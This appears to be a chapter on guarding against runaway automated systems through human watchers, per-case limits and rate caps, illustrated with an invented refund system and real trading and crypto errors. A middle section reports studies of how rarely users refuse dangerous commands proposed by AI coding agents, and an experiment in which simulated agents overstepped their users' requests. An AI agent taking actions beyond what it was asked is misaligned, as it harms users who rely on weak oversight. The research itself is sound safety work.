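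Researchers still disagree about why watchers begin to fail to report signals. Watchers may become less able to distinguish a signal from the background, they may see it but want more evidence before reporting it, or they may stop looking. The remedy depends on the cause, since a clearer screen won't help someone who has stopped looking at it.

People are worse at detecting rare events. In a 1960s experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, people saw a row of six discs every two seconds and had to report when one was slightly larger than the rest. The share of rows with a larger disc varied from 2% to 36%, and people caught a smaller share of the larger discs when they were rarer.

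The typical decline curves that Klein and Feltmate reproduce come from experiments with about 30 signals an hour, whereas someone watching the refund system might wait a year for a serious fault. Laboratory results may therefore understate the problem. On the other hand, some early critics found only a slow and occasional decline in realistic simulations of radar and sonar watches, and a payments manager's job is unlike the laboratory task of watching a clock hand for two hours. The research gives the retailer good reason to expect lapses, but no reliable way to estimate how many.

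### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Warnings meant to draw people's attention to a problem can fail, as an error at the London broker of the US bank Citigroup shows. A person made the original mistake, but an automated system then acted on it. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined the firm £27.8 million and published a detailed timeline in its *Final Notice* (2024). The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises UK banks, fined it a further £33.9 million in its own *Final Notice* (2024).

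On the morning of a UK bank holiday, a trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million, but typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for their value. At about $7,700 a unit, the order came to $444 billion. The trader then checked the total in one field, which showed the expected figure of −58,000,000 because a data feed was down and the software had used −1 as the price. Other fields showed the true total.

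Next, a pop-up listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible unless the trader scrolled down. Some came from *hard limits*, which block a case outright. Most came from *soft limits*, which warn the user but allow an override. The trader overrode all the soft warnings with one click, without reading the whole list. A final confirmation box showed that the remaining orders were worth about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended sale, and the trader clicked "OK".

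An algorithm began selling shares at 8:56:40. The trader noticed the error at 9:07, when a separate risk screen showed a large and growing position in the wrong direction, and cancelled the order at 9:10:30 after several attempts. Noticing the error took more than ten minutes, and deciding what to do and stopping the algorithm took another three and a half. By then the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and the firm went on to lose $48 million.

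Other staff were also supposed to monitor these orders. The desk that normally did so had handed its duties to another desk at 8:48 because of staff leave. Within six seconds of the start of the sale, the monitoring software produced 284 alerts about large orders, and the covering desk escalated none of them. Its staff were ringing other trading desks and checking newswires to find out why the market was falling. A third team, whose software filtered out all but eight of the alerts, raised the matter by email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

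Automatic controls did much better. Hard limits stopped $248 billion of the order, and other checks blocked a further $7 billion. Once selling had begun, the trading software suspended orders worth another $163 billion. The soft warnings did not stop any of the order. The FCA concluded that a hard limit on the value of the whole basket would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a limit since 2013, and the London desk got one 11 days after the error.

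Regulators publish notices about the mornings when warnings fail, so a case like this can't show how often people heed them.

### How often people approve what they should refuse

Many AI agents that write software ask the user's permission before they run a command or change a file. Users of Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

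Most of the commands that users are asked to approve are harmless, so an approval rate of 97% doesn't prove that users are careless. To find out whether people would catch a harmful command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and gave them a coding task. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

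Anthropic published these figures to promote an automatic reviewer that replaces the requests, so it has an interest in human review looking poor. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they worked in an artificial environment where none of their own files were at risk, though they knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

Many users also say that they don't read permission requests carefully. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners how they handle these requests. Just under half said they read them carefully, a third skim them, and a fifth approve by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. People rarely exaggerate their own carelessness, so it may be more common than they reported. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests".

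The problem lies partly in the approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the request was uninformative; it might show a short command that ran a script, but not what the script would do to the user's files.

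Scrutiny seems to decline over months as well as within a session. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. From their earliest reviews to their latest, the average number of comments per review fell by 22%. The agents' code may have improved, which would justify more approvals and fewer comments, and the study had no direct measure of code quality. But the same projects didn't become more lenient towards code written by people.

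People did much better in one experiment with everyday tasks such as email and purchases. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) showed participants 18 actions by a simulated agent, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who judged each action separately approved 40% of the 7 and blocked the rest. A second group could set rules in advance, such as never letting the agent delete anything, but they mostly chose "ask", which sent the decision back to them. They then allowed more of the excessive actions than the first group.

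A refusal rate of 60% is far above the 13.6% in Anthropic's test. The comparison is loose because the two studies differed in their participants, their tasks and how obvious the danger was. They also differed in how often danger appeared, which fits the vigilance research. More than a third of the actions in Yan's experiment deserved refusal, while Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command in a whole session. A fault in a normally reliable system is closer to Anthropic's case.

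### The case for watchers

A stopping condition needs a measurable event that someone has thought of in advance, while a person can notice that something looks odd without having anticipated it. In the Citigroup error, the trader knew what position the desk should have had, saw a different one on the screen, and cancelled the order. At that point, 42 share orders worth $24.6 billion were still active and no automatic control had suspended them.

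People who work with AI agents also do more than click on permission requests. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which covers the same Anthropic research, describes the increase as small. Anthropic also found that users refuse only 3% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes. People seem to use their judgement when a question is worth thinking about and doesn't come up every few seconds.

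These are good reasons to keep people involved, but they don't show that a person can replace a stopping condition. A condition can be based on the harm, so the people who set it don't need to foresee the cause. Nobody at Knight would have predicted that a reused flag would revive a function abandoned nine years earlier. An enforced limit on the 33 Account would still have stopped the trading, because it would have depended only on the size of the position.

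The reply works only if the system measures the right harm. A limit on money paid out would catch the hundredfold error, whatever its cause, but not the wrongful refusals, which reduce the amount paid. The retailer could count refusals, which would rise from 25 an hour to about 75, but someone would have to think to count them. The slow drift is even harder to catch, because the system records each wrong approval as a correct one. The defenders of human judgement are right that no simple threshold is enough here.

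Article 14 of the EU's AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but this requirement doesn't apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review.

Article 14 is compatible with the argument against relying on watchers, because an organisation can provide a stop button alongside an automatic stop. The article also calls for overseers to be aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, so it already allows for fallible human oversight. An organisation that provides only a screen and a stop button may comply with the article and still have no limit on its losses.

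### What is left for the watcher

The exposure formula can help to divide the work. Dividing the largest acceptable loss by the harm per hour gives the time available to stop a fault. If the retailer will accept a loss of £10,000 from any one fault, it has:

- 18 seconds for the hundredfold error
- 30 minutes for the double payment
- 5 hours for the wrongful refusals
- 12½ hours for the slow drift, once it has reached its full size.

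No one can reliably act within 18 seconds. Thirty minutes is sometimes enough, but not when the fault begins at 3 a.m. or the usual staff are on leave, so both faults need an automatic stop. People can act quickly enough against the refusals and the drift if they know about them.

The people watching the system therefore do their main work before and after the emergency. Beforehand, they decide which harms to measure and how much loss to accept. After a stop, they find the cause and decide whether to restart the system. They can take as long as they need because the harm is no longer growing. Knight's engineers might well have found the missing code if the router had been off while they looked.

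Between emergencies, people should look for faults that no stop condition covers. The research suggests making that work bearable with short shifts, real breaks, feedback on what the watcher caught and missed, and a few informative questions instead of hundreds of routine ones. Watchers also need permission to halt the system before they can explain what is wrong.

None of this is enough for the slow drift. A person would have twelve and a half hours to press a button, which is ample time, but would see nothing unusual while watching the refunds go out.

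## Limits on the single case

A per-case limit takes effect before the money leaves, so nobody has to react within 18 seconds. It is also simple to build, because the software only has to compare two figures. The hard part is deciding which figures to compare and where to set the limit.

### Four kinds of limit

An *absolute maximum* is one fixed figure for every case, such as £600 for a refund. The software checks only the amount, so little can go wrong. But a figure high enough for washing machines is far too high for most other goods. The software could refund £599 for a £6 phone case, and the maximum would not prevent it.

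A *relative maximum* compares the amount with what the case should be worth. For the retailer, that is the price on the original order, so a £599 refund for a £6 phone case would fail. Tamilnad Mercantile Bank in India adopted a limit of this kind after it mistakenly credited 90 billion rupees, or about $1.1 billion, to an auto-rickshaw driver in September 2023. When a transaction is far above the customer's usual amount, staff now ring the customer before releasing the money, according to Outlook Business' *How ₹9,000-Cr Error Forced Tamilnad Mercantile Bank To Rebuild Its Tech*.

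The comparison depends on an accurate reference figure. A new customer has no usual amount, and a fault that corrupts the order records will corrupt the comparison too. The retailer can use both kinds of maximum, so that the £600 limit still holds when the order records are wrong. Both must also be placed where every payment has to go through them. At the Indian bank, an employee uploaded the payment file by hand, which bypassed the automated checks.

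A *limit on reach* restricts how many people or objects one command may affect. Suppose the retailer recalls a faulty kettle and a manager tells the system to refund everyone who bought one. Each refund is small, but a typing error in the product code could send money to thousands of people who bought something else. With a limit of 100 customers per command, the software would pay the first hundred and hold the rest until someone had checked them. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* similarly recommends that engineers apply a software change to a small fraction of traffic first, then expand it in stages.

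*Referral* to a person can accompany any of these limits, and that person's authority can also have a limit. A clerk might approve refunds of up to £2,000 and refer larger ones to a manager.

### Hard and soft limits

A soft limit relies on the person who may have made a mistake to catch it. The trader in Citigroup's 2022 error dismissed 646 soft warnings at once, according to PRA figures. Linklaters suggests that the screen's design may have led traders to form the habit of doing this.

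Soft limits are still useful when the user often has information that the software lacks, such as a client's plan to place an unusually large order. But a fully automated decision has no user to warn. A soft limit on the refund system would log a warning, and the payment would still go out. Limits on automated decisions therefore have to be hard, and only someone outside the system should be able to override them.

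A hard limit can also be too high to stop a mistaken order. Citigroup had a hard limit of $2 billion on each stock in a basket. The mistaken basket held 349 stocks worth $444 billion, an average of about $1.3 billion each, so an order of average size passed. The trader had meant to place orders averaging about $166,000. Citigroup later cut the limit to $250 million, but 349 orders just below that figure would still total $87 billion, so the desk also needed a limit on the whole basket.

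Limits also go out of date. The FCA found that Citigroup had raised the threshold of another important control when markets became volatile at the start of the Covid pandemic, then failed to review whether the new level was effective. An organisation that raises a limit for an emergency should set a date for lowering it.

### Three ways to set the number

One method is to take a high percentile of past cases that were correct. It shows how much work the limit will create. The refund system approves 12,000 refunds a day and a clerk can handle 60, so:

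| Limit set at | Correct refunds referred a day | Clerks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 99th percentile | 120 | 2 |
| 99.9th percentile (£600) | 12 | 0.2 |
| 99.99th percentile | about 1 | 0.02 |

At £600, the retailer needs a fifth of one clerk's time. Someone should first check the large refunds in the sample, because old errors left in the records would push the limit up. The retailer should also recalculate the figure when its prices or products change. A percentile doesn't measure harm, however. If the retailer sold cars, the 99.9th percentile might be £40,000, and one wrong refund of that size could be more than it was willing to lose.

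Another method starts from the largest loss the organisation can absorb. If that is £10,000, as in the previous section, it might seem that any limit up to £10,000 would do. That would be true if only one case went wrong, but a common-cause error makes many wrong at once. The limit therefore has to satisfy:

Per-case limit ≤ acceptable loss ÷ wrong cases before the system stops

At 500 refunds an hour, 17 wrong payments of £600 take about two minutes and cost £10,200. If the retailer needs six minutes to stop the system, 50 refunds will go out and the limit has to be £200. If it needs half an hour, 250 will go out and the limit has to fall to £40, which is the average refund, so the software would refer a large share of its work to clerks.

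The percentile thus gives the lowest limit the retailer can staff, and the acceptable loss gives the highest limit it can risk. If the lowest is above the highest, no per-case limit is enough on its own. The retailer then has to hire more clerks, slow the system down or find a faster way to stop it.

The third consideration is whether anyone can undo the effect. The retailer might allow automatic refunds of up to £2,000 as store credit, which it can cancel until the customer spends it, but only £600 by bank transfer. The retailer can also make an effect reversible by delaying it. If the software queues large transfers overnight, a mistake found before morning causes no loss beyond the delay.

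### The hundredfold error meets a £600 limit

The hundredfold error multiplies each refund by 100, so a £600 limit lets through only refunds that should have been £6 or less. The retailer makes 50 refunds of that size an hour, averaging £4, and the error raises that average to £400.

| Per hour | Normal running, £600 limit | Fault, no limit | Fault, £600 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds paid automatically | 500 | 500 | 50 |
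| Money paid automatically | about £20,000 | £2,000,000 | £20,000 |
| Overpaid because of the fault | £0 | £1,980,000 | £19,800 |
| Refunds referred | 0.5 | 0 | 450 |

The limit cuts the loss by 99%, but it also hides the fault from anyone watching the total. The software is paying out £20,000 an hour, the same as when it works properly, so a cap on total value would not trigger. The totals match because, in this example, the smallest tenth of refunds normally accounts for 1% of the money and the fault multiplies that by 100. Another retailer's total might rise or fall, but a per-case limit can always make a serious fault look smaller in the accounts than it is.

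The sign of trouble is a jump in referrals from one every two hours to one every eight seconds. Clearing them would take 180 clerks. If a manager responds to the backlog by approving the whole queue, or if the software releases claims that have waited too long, the retailer still loses the money. The retailer therefore has to hold each payment until someone has checked it.

A smaller error can lose more money under the same limit. If the fault multiplied amounts by ten, every refund originally worth £60 or less would still go through. If those refunds normally total £8,000 an hour, the retailer would overpay £72,000 an hour, more than three times the loss from the hundredfold error. A maximum based on the price of the order would block the overpayments in both cases, unless the fault had also altered the recorded price.

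The double payment gets past both the £600 limit and a relative maximum that checks payments one at a time, because each payment is the right size. If the software adds up everything it has refunded on an order, though, the second payment fails because it brings the total to twice the price. No version of the limit catches the slow drift, in which fraudsters claim ordinary sums for goods they really bought.

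### Three enormous mistakes

In April 2024, Citigroup credited $81 trillion to a customer's account instead of $280. A payments employee and a second official assigned to check the transaction both missed the error, according to Reuters' *Citigroup mistakenly credits customer account with $81 trillion* (2025), which cites the Financial Times. A third employee noticed it an hour and a half after the bank processed the payment. The reversal took several more hours, and no money left the bank.

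Citigroup told Lake (2025), in *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning*, that a payment of this size could not have gone through and that other controls would have stopped any funds from leaving. That is plausible, but Citigroup's internal ledger still accepted an entry about 540 times the bank's market value. An internal report also listed ten near misses of at least $1 billion that year, and a large bank could have paid some of those sums.

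On 15 October 2025, the US firm Paxos accidentally created $300 trillion of PayPal's *stablecoin*, a digital token meant to be worth one dollar (Bloomberg, *Paxos Mistakenly Issues $300 Trillion of PayPal Stablecoin*, 2025). That is more than double the world's annual economic output. Paxos said it spotted the mistake immediately, and it destroyed the tokens 22 minutes later (American Banker, *Paxos mints, burns $300 trillion in PayPal stablecoin error*). The tokens never left Paxos's own wallets.

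DL News found that the same wallet had destroyed 300 million tokens minutes earlier and created 300 million shortly afterwards. If 300 million was the intended figure, the amount was exactly a million times too large, which suggests a confusion of units. Paxos called it only "an internal technical error". A maximum set relative to the dollars available to back new tokens would have blocked the transaction.

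The cryptocurrency exchange Bithumb made a smaller mistake that did more harm. On 6 February 2026, an employee paying out prizes from a promotion entered bitcoin instead of South Korean won. Bithumb credited 249 customers with a total of 620,000 bitcoins, worth about $41 billion, instead of 620,000 won, or $420 (Jin, 2026, *Bithumb's Bitcoin blooper exposes structural weakness at crypto exchanges*). At its last quarterly count, the exchange had held fewer than 43,000 bitcoins, and all but 175 belonged to customers.

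The error occurred around 7 p.m., according to the Financial Services Commission's *FSC Holds Meeting to Review Situations over Bithumb's Erroneous Payouts* (2026). Bithumb noticed it at 7:20 and suspended trading and withdrawals about 15 minutes later, as Korea JoongAng Daily's *Bithumb mistakenly records 620,000 bitcoin token payout, exposes internal structural flaws* (2026) reported. By then customers had sold 1,788 of the bitcoins, and the price on the exchange had fallen by as much as 17%, according to The Korea Herald's *Beyond a 'fat finger'*.

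Bithumb recovered almost everything, but about 125 bitcoins, worth some $8 million at the time, were still missing a few days later. The Korea Times (2026) reported that Bithumb has also paid users about 2.5 billion won ($1.6 million) in compensation.

All three firms' systems accepted an absurd figure. Paxos reversed its mistake after 22 minutes, Bithumb took about 35 minutes to suspend trading, and Citigroup needed several hours to undo the credit. If the retailer's hundredfold error ran for the 90 minutes it took Citigroup to notice its own mistake, it would cost the retailer nearly £3 million. The firms suffered little harm because the entries were still inside their own systems. Bithumb's mistake was by far the smallest in dollars, but it was the only one that let outsiders trade with the money. If an organisation can put a hard limit in only one place, it should choose the last point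 before the effect leaves its control.

### More approvers or an automatic block

Bithumb's chief executive told the South Korean parliament that the company had left out a multiple-approval step while upgrading its system. He also admitted that it had no separate account to limit promotional payouts. Asked whether the system could have credited even 10 million bitcoins, he replied, "In theory, yes," according to Financial News' *'60 Trillion Won Ghost Coin Scandal' Exposes Lax Oversight by Financial Regulators* (2026).

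A separate account is a simple and strong protection. If the prize account had held only 620,000 won, the employee could not have paid out more than that by mistake. Bithumb's rival Upbit told The Korea Herald that it pays promotional rewards from assets set aside for them, and that since 2017 its software has blocked the distribution of coins Upbit doesn't hold.

In April, South Korea's regulator announced changes for all exchanges, in *Real-Time Balance Reconciliation and Enhanced Internal Control Required for Virtual Asset Exchanges* (2026). Exchanges will have to block a payout automatically if its unit or quantity differs from the plan. A third party will have to cross-check payments at entry, and larger sums will need more senior or multiple approvals. The Bank of Korea, the central bank, has also called for double checks on staff entries, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Bithumb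 Bitcoin Mistaken Payment Incident*.

The automatic block is the stronger of these measures. At Citigroup, a second person checked and still approved $81 trillion. Extra approvers help most when they work from separate information. A retailer's clerk who sees "£4,000 refund: approve?" twelve times a day, when the refunds are almost always justified, will probably get used to approving. If the clerk has to look up the order and type in the correct amount, the software can compare the two figures. This takes longer, but it is manageable at twelve referrals a day.

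### When the number is right and the unit is wrong

The employees at Bithumb and the brokerage Samsung Securities both typed the correct number. The Samsung Securities employee entered dividends as shares instead of cash in 2018, a mistake that Korea JoongAng Daily compares with Bithumb's. Citigroup's trader in 2022 typed the right value, 58 million, into the quantity field. The Norwegian lottery error began when software wrongly converted amounts in euro cents, according to the South China Morning Post.

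A limit on the number alone does not catch such errors. Software that accepts any entry up to a million will accept both 620,000 won and 620,000 bitcoins. To catch the error, it has to convert every amount into one currency before comparing it with the limit, using a price from a source that the fault hasn't affected. Citigroup's trader checked a total that looked correct only because a missing price had become −1.

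Comparing a payout with a plan, as the Korean rule requires, avoids some of this difficulty. The plan should come from someone other than the person entering the payment; otherwise the same mistake could appear in both.

A maximum also catches only errors that make a payment too large. If the refund software treated pounds as pence, a customer owed £40 would receive 40p, well below any maximum. The retailer would save money and might not notice the error until customers complained. To catch this, the software also needs a minimum, such as a rule that holds any full refund that differs from the order price by more than a few pence.

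### Splitting a large action into small ones

Anyone who can split a case can get around a limit on its size, and people often do this for legitimate reasons. In May 2018, a client asked Citigroup to carry out a matching purchase and sale of 3,516,027 shares at the day's closing price, to move a holding from another bank. The exchange rejected the purchase because it exceeded the €20 million limit on a single order. The PRA says staff then split the purchase into orders for 2,000,000 and 1,516,027 shares and submitted those instead.

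The larger order went through with no price limit. The other missed the close, and staff had not yet noticed that the exchange had also rejected the matching sale. The one-sided purchase pushed the price up. The price fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

The staff weren't trying to evade a control. Citigroup's own review concluded that its software should have been able to split the trade automatically to avoid rejection. But once splitting is routine, the limit no longer restricts the size of the whole transaction. This trade was 1.5 times the number of shares normally traded in a day, and a relative limit on the full amount would have flagged it however many pieces staff sent.

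The refund system could fail in the same way. Its software might divide a £900 refund for a washing machine into two payments of £450, or a fraudster might submit five claims for £500 each. The remedy is to apply the limit to the total of all payments on one order, to one customer or under one command. The check also has to come before any program divides the work. At Knight Capital, the average trade was only about 100 shares, and the router no longer compared the total of those trades with the original order.

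Adding up related refunds works only if the software can tell which ones belong together. A fraudster with five accounts looks like five customers. An unusual number of refunds just below £600 would be a clue, but when refunds have no recorded link, the retailer has to count everything it pays out over a period.

### Decisions without a price

A refusal, a deletion or a diagnosis has no amount to compare with £600. Limits on these decisions need another measure, which should reflect how much the decision could harm the person it affects.

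For a refusal, the simplest substitute is the sum at stake. The retailer might let the software refuse claims of up to £100 and refer larger ones to a clerk. But the average refund claim is only £40, so most of the wrongful refusals in the earlier example would still go through. A benefits agency could count the weeks of income a person would lose before an appeal could restore it.

A stricter rule would set the limit for refusals at zero, so that the software could approve claims but never refuse them. If checking a refusal takes as long as approving a refund, the retailer's 600 refusals a day would occupy about ten clerks. Their wages would be a real cost, but a small one compared with those of the 200 clerks the system replaced. If the fault then tripled the refusals, clerks would see 1,800 a day and could pay the valid claims among them. A zero limit is usually the right choice for adverse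 decisions with serious effects, such as stopping someone's benefits.

For a deletion, the substitute can be the number of items, their share of the whole and whether another copy exists. Google advises engineers to watch for a new configuration file that is smaller than the last by a certain percentage. The system should keep running on the old version until a person approves the new one. The percentage matters more than the count, because deleting 1,000 files may be routine in an archive of a million and a disaster in a folder of 1,200.

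Automated messages can affect people even when no money moves. Some recipients of the wrong lottery messages in Norway planned holidays or flat purchases before learning the truth, and Norsk Tipping's chief executive resigned, according to CBS News' *Thousands of Norwegians mistakenly told they won millions in lottery*. The company could have sent the first hundred messages and held the other 47,000 or so until someone had compared the amounts with the prize fund.

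Diagnosis is harder to limit because the harm depends on what happens next. A hospital could let software order another blood test on its own but require a doctor's approval for surgery. This guards against wrong diagnoses that lead to treatment, but not against a missed cancer, where the software reports that nothing is wrong and nobody does anything. For those cases, the hospital has to restrict when the software can give an all-clear, for instance by not letting it send home a patient with certain symptoms.

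The software already produces a confidence score, so the hospital could instead refer every diagnosis that scores below 95%. This may help with ambiguous scans, but if a badly calibrated scanner makes every image look healthy, the software may be highly confident about all of them.

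## Caps per hour and per day

A per-case limit compares each refund with a set figure, so it can't show that the retailer has already paid the same refund or that refusals have tripled since midday. A cap per hour or per day can catch both, depending on what the retailer counts, how it counts and where it sets the cap.

### Three ways to count an hour

Suppose the retailer caps refunds at £28,000 an hour. The simplest way to enforce this is a *fixed window*, in which the running total resets to zero on the hour. Web services limit each user's requests in the same way. *Firewall rate limit strategies*, a guide from the software company Appwrite, describes windows that start and end at set clock times, with no further penalty for a user who exceeds the limit.

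The weakness of a fixed window is that it can let through twice the limit around the boundary with the next window, according to Arcjet's *Rate-limiting algorithms compared*. Suppose the refund software restarts at 2:58 p.m. after maintenance, having paid nothing since 2:00, and the hundredfold error begins at once. At £2 million an hour, it pays £28,000 in about 50 seconds. The cap then holds back all refunds until 3:00, when the total resets to zero and another £28,000 goes out in the next 50 seconds. The retailer has paid £56,000 in under three minutes without exceeding its cap in either hour. On an ordinary afternoon, it would already have paid about £19,000 by 2:58, so the two bursts would total about £37,000.

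A *sliding window* closes this gap. Before each refund, the software adds up the refunds it has paid in the preceding 60 minutes, so at 3:01 it still counts those made at 2:58. Refunds therefore cannot exceed £28,000 in any 60-minute period.

The software has to store the time and amount of every recent payment, which is easy for 500 refunds an hour. Services with millions of requests often estimate the total instead. The software company Upstash gives a formula that takes the count from the previous fixed window, scales it by the share of that window still inside the period, and adds the current count. If the retailer paid £20,000 between 2:00 and 3:00 and has paid £6,000 since, the estimate at 3:15 is:

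£20,000 × 45/60 + £6,000 = £21,000

Upstash notes that this assumes an even flow in the previous window, which is a poor assumption for faults. If the software paid out £28,000 in the last five minutes before 3:00, the estimate at 3:55 would count only a twelfth of it. By then the software could have paid another £25,700, making nearly £54,000 in an hour, so the retailer should keep the full list.

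Upstash describes a *token bucket* that refills at a constant rate up to a maximum. Each request removes one token, and the software rejects a request if the bucket is empty. For refunds, one token can stand for £1. Suppose the bucket holds up to 6,000 tokens and gains 22,000 an hour. A £40 refund takes 40 tokens, and a £500 refund has to wait if only 300 are left.

Starting from a full bucket, the software can pay at most £28,000 in an hour, the same as under the other two methods. Over a day it can pay at most £534,000, whereas 24 fixed windows of £28,000 would allow £672,000. The bucket's size limits sudden bursts, and the refill rate limits the cost of a long fault. The refill rate has to be above the normal payment rate of £20,000 an hour, or the bucket will eventually empty even when nothing is wrong.

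### Counting money before it leaves

Suppose the retailer's bank confirms each payment two hours after the software sends it, and only confirmed payments count toward the cap. During the hundredfold error, the software could send £4 million before the first faulty payment was counted. The software therefore has to count each refund when it commits to paying it, as the EU's trading regulation requires for orders.

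If a payment fails, the software can subtract it from the total, but only after the bank confirms the failure. A payment that gets no reply may still have gone through.

Counting early isn't enough when several servers share one cap. Suppose the total stands at £27,500 and two servers each have a £400 refund to pay:

1. Server A reads the total, £27,500.
2. Server B reads the same total before A has updated it.
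3. Each calculates a new total of £27,900, which is under the cap, and pays.

The retailer has now paid £28,300. An overspend of £300 hardly matters, but if 50 servers did this at the same moment, the total would reach £47,500.

The remedy is to reserve the money before issuing a refund. One shared counter checks the total and adds the new amount in a single step that no other request can interrupt. When server A requests £400, the counter approves it and raises the total to £27,900. It then rejects server B's request, which would exceed the cap. If the counter doesn't respond, the server has to treat the request as rejected. The retailer could instead give each server its own £14,000 limit, but one server might then hold back valid refunds while the other still had money available.

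Google uses reservations for work on its data centres. *Help protect your datacenters with safety constraints*, by Perot and Schulman, describes a central service that other programs must consult before they change a machine. The service checks each request against every relevant limit. If it approves the request, it records the approval in the same step, so the next request is checked against a smaller allowance.

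*CAPA*, by Liu, Scott and colleagues, describes a similar arrangement for the networks inside Google's data centres. Before changing a piece of equipment, an engineer's program must *drain* it, or move its traffic elsewhere. The system blocks the drain if too little network capacity would remain. An approved drain reserves part of the spare capacity, so several teams can work at once without jointly taking too much.

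### Where the £28,000 comes from

The hourly total varies because both the number of refunds and their size vary. If customers make claims independently of each other and at a steady average rate, the standard deviation of the total is:

√[number of refunds × (average² + standard deviation²)] = √[500 × (40² + 60²)] ≈ £1,600

A cap five standard deviations above the £20,000 average is therefore £28,000. If hourly totals followed a bell curve, they would exceed the cap about once in 400 years. Because a few refunds are very large, totals would exceed it more often than that, though still rarely.

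The same calculation gives caps for other periods:

| Period | Average total | Standard deviation | Cap | Margin above average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | £3,300 | £660 | £6,600 | 99% |
| 1 hour | £20,000 | £1,600 | £28,000 | 40% |
| 1 day | £480,000 | £7,900 | £520,000 | 8% |

Chance variation cancels out over longer periods, so a daily cap can be set closer to the average than an hourly one. Suppose a fault adds 20% to every refund. The hourly total rises to £24,000 and never reaches the hourly cap, but the daily total reaches its cap of £520,000 after nearly 22 hours, when the retailer has overpaid about £87,000. The hourly cap is meant to stop large, fast faults, while the daily cap is for smaller faults that persist. A fault that adds less than £40,000 a day will usually stay under both caps, and it could cost more than £14 million in a year.

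The cap depends heavily on the assumption that returns are independent. In practice, customers return more goods after Christmas, at weekends and when a manufacturer recalls a product. Suppose the average rate varies from hour to hour with a standard deviation of 20%, or £4,000. The standard deviation of the hourly total is then √(1,600² + 4,000²), or about £4,300, and the cap has to rise to about £41,500. The double payment, which brings the total to £40,000, would usually stay under the cap.

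A longer period doesn't help much if demand rises or falls across all customers on the same days, because shared variation doesn't cancel out. If daily demand has a standard deviation of 10%, the daily cap rises from £520,000 to about £720,000.

A real retailer should therefore take its standard deviation from at least a year of actual totals. It should also remove the variation it can predict, for example by setting one cap for January and another for June. The invented retailer has steady demand, so it can use caps of £28,000 per hour and £520,000 per day.

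### The double payment meets the caps

Suppose the hourly cap uses fixed windows and, at midnight, the system starts paying every refund twice. Payments double to £40,000 an hour and reach the cap after 42 minutes. By then the retailer has wrongly paid £14,000. For the next 18 minutes it pays nobody, which delays about 150 valid refunds. At 1 a.m. the total returns to zero and the duplicates resume.

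This repeats every hour until about 6:24 p.m., when the day's total reaches £520,000, including £260,000 spent on duplicates. Without any caps, the loss by midnight would have been £480,000. The caps nearly halve that loss, but the daily total also resets at midnight and the losses start again. If the first breach had halted the system until someone restarted it, the retailer would have lost £14,000.

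The other counting methods react sooner:

| Method | Time until the cap holds back a refund | Wrongly paid by then | Wrongly paid in each later hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window | 42 minutes | £14,000 | £14,000 |
| Sliding window | 24 minutes | £8,000 | £14,000 |
| Token bucket | 20 minutes | £6,700 | £11,000 |

At midnight, a fixed window starts with its whole £28,000 unused. A sliding window still includes the £20,000 from the previous hour, so it allows only £8,000 of extra payments. The retailer was willing to lose £10,000 from any one fault. With either the sliding window or the token bucket, losses are within that figure when the cap first takes effect, but they exceed it if payments then continue.

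The retailer could do slightly better by capping the number of refunds as well as their total value. Refunds average 500 an hour with a standard deviation of about 22, so a cap five standard deviations above the average is about 610. With duplicates, the count reaches that cap in 37 minutes. The count isn't affected by the price of a few expensive washing machines, so its cap can be set closer to the normal level.

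As with referrals, the software must keep the refunds that a cap holds back until someone has checked them. During an hour of double payments, the cap holds back £12,000, half of it duplicates. Releasing the queue when the next hour begins would only delay paying those duplicates.

Caps also work alongside per-case limits. If a fault multiplies refunds by ten, the system still pays out £80,000 an hour under the £600 limit. It therefore reaches a £28,000 cap in 21 minutes, with about £25,000 overpaid. That is still well above £10,000, but without the cap the loss would keep growing. Neither limit stops the hundredfold error, because the hourly total stays at the usual £20,000, so the retailer also needs a cap on referrals.

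### Counting refusals

A cap on money can't catch the wrongful refusals, because they reduce payments, from £20,000 to £18,000 an hour. A minimum on the hourly total would also be little use, because about one normal hour in ten is that low by chance.

The number of refusals gives a much clearer signal, because it rises from 25 an hour to 75. If refusals are independent, the standard deviation of the hourly count is 5, the square root of 25, so a cap five standard deviations above the average is 50 an hour. With the fault, refusals reach that cap after 40 minutes, when the software has wrongly refused about 33 customers.

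At that point, the software should stop refusing claims and send them to clerks, who can pay the valid ones. Holding the claims would leave customers without their money, which is the harm the cap is meant to limit. If the cap resets every hour, the software wrongly refuses about 33 more customers each hour, or about 800 a day instead of 1,200. Adding a daily cap of about 720 refusals would reduce the wrongful refusals to 480 a day.

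### Child benefit in 2025

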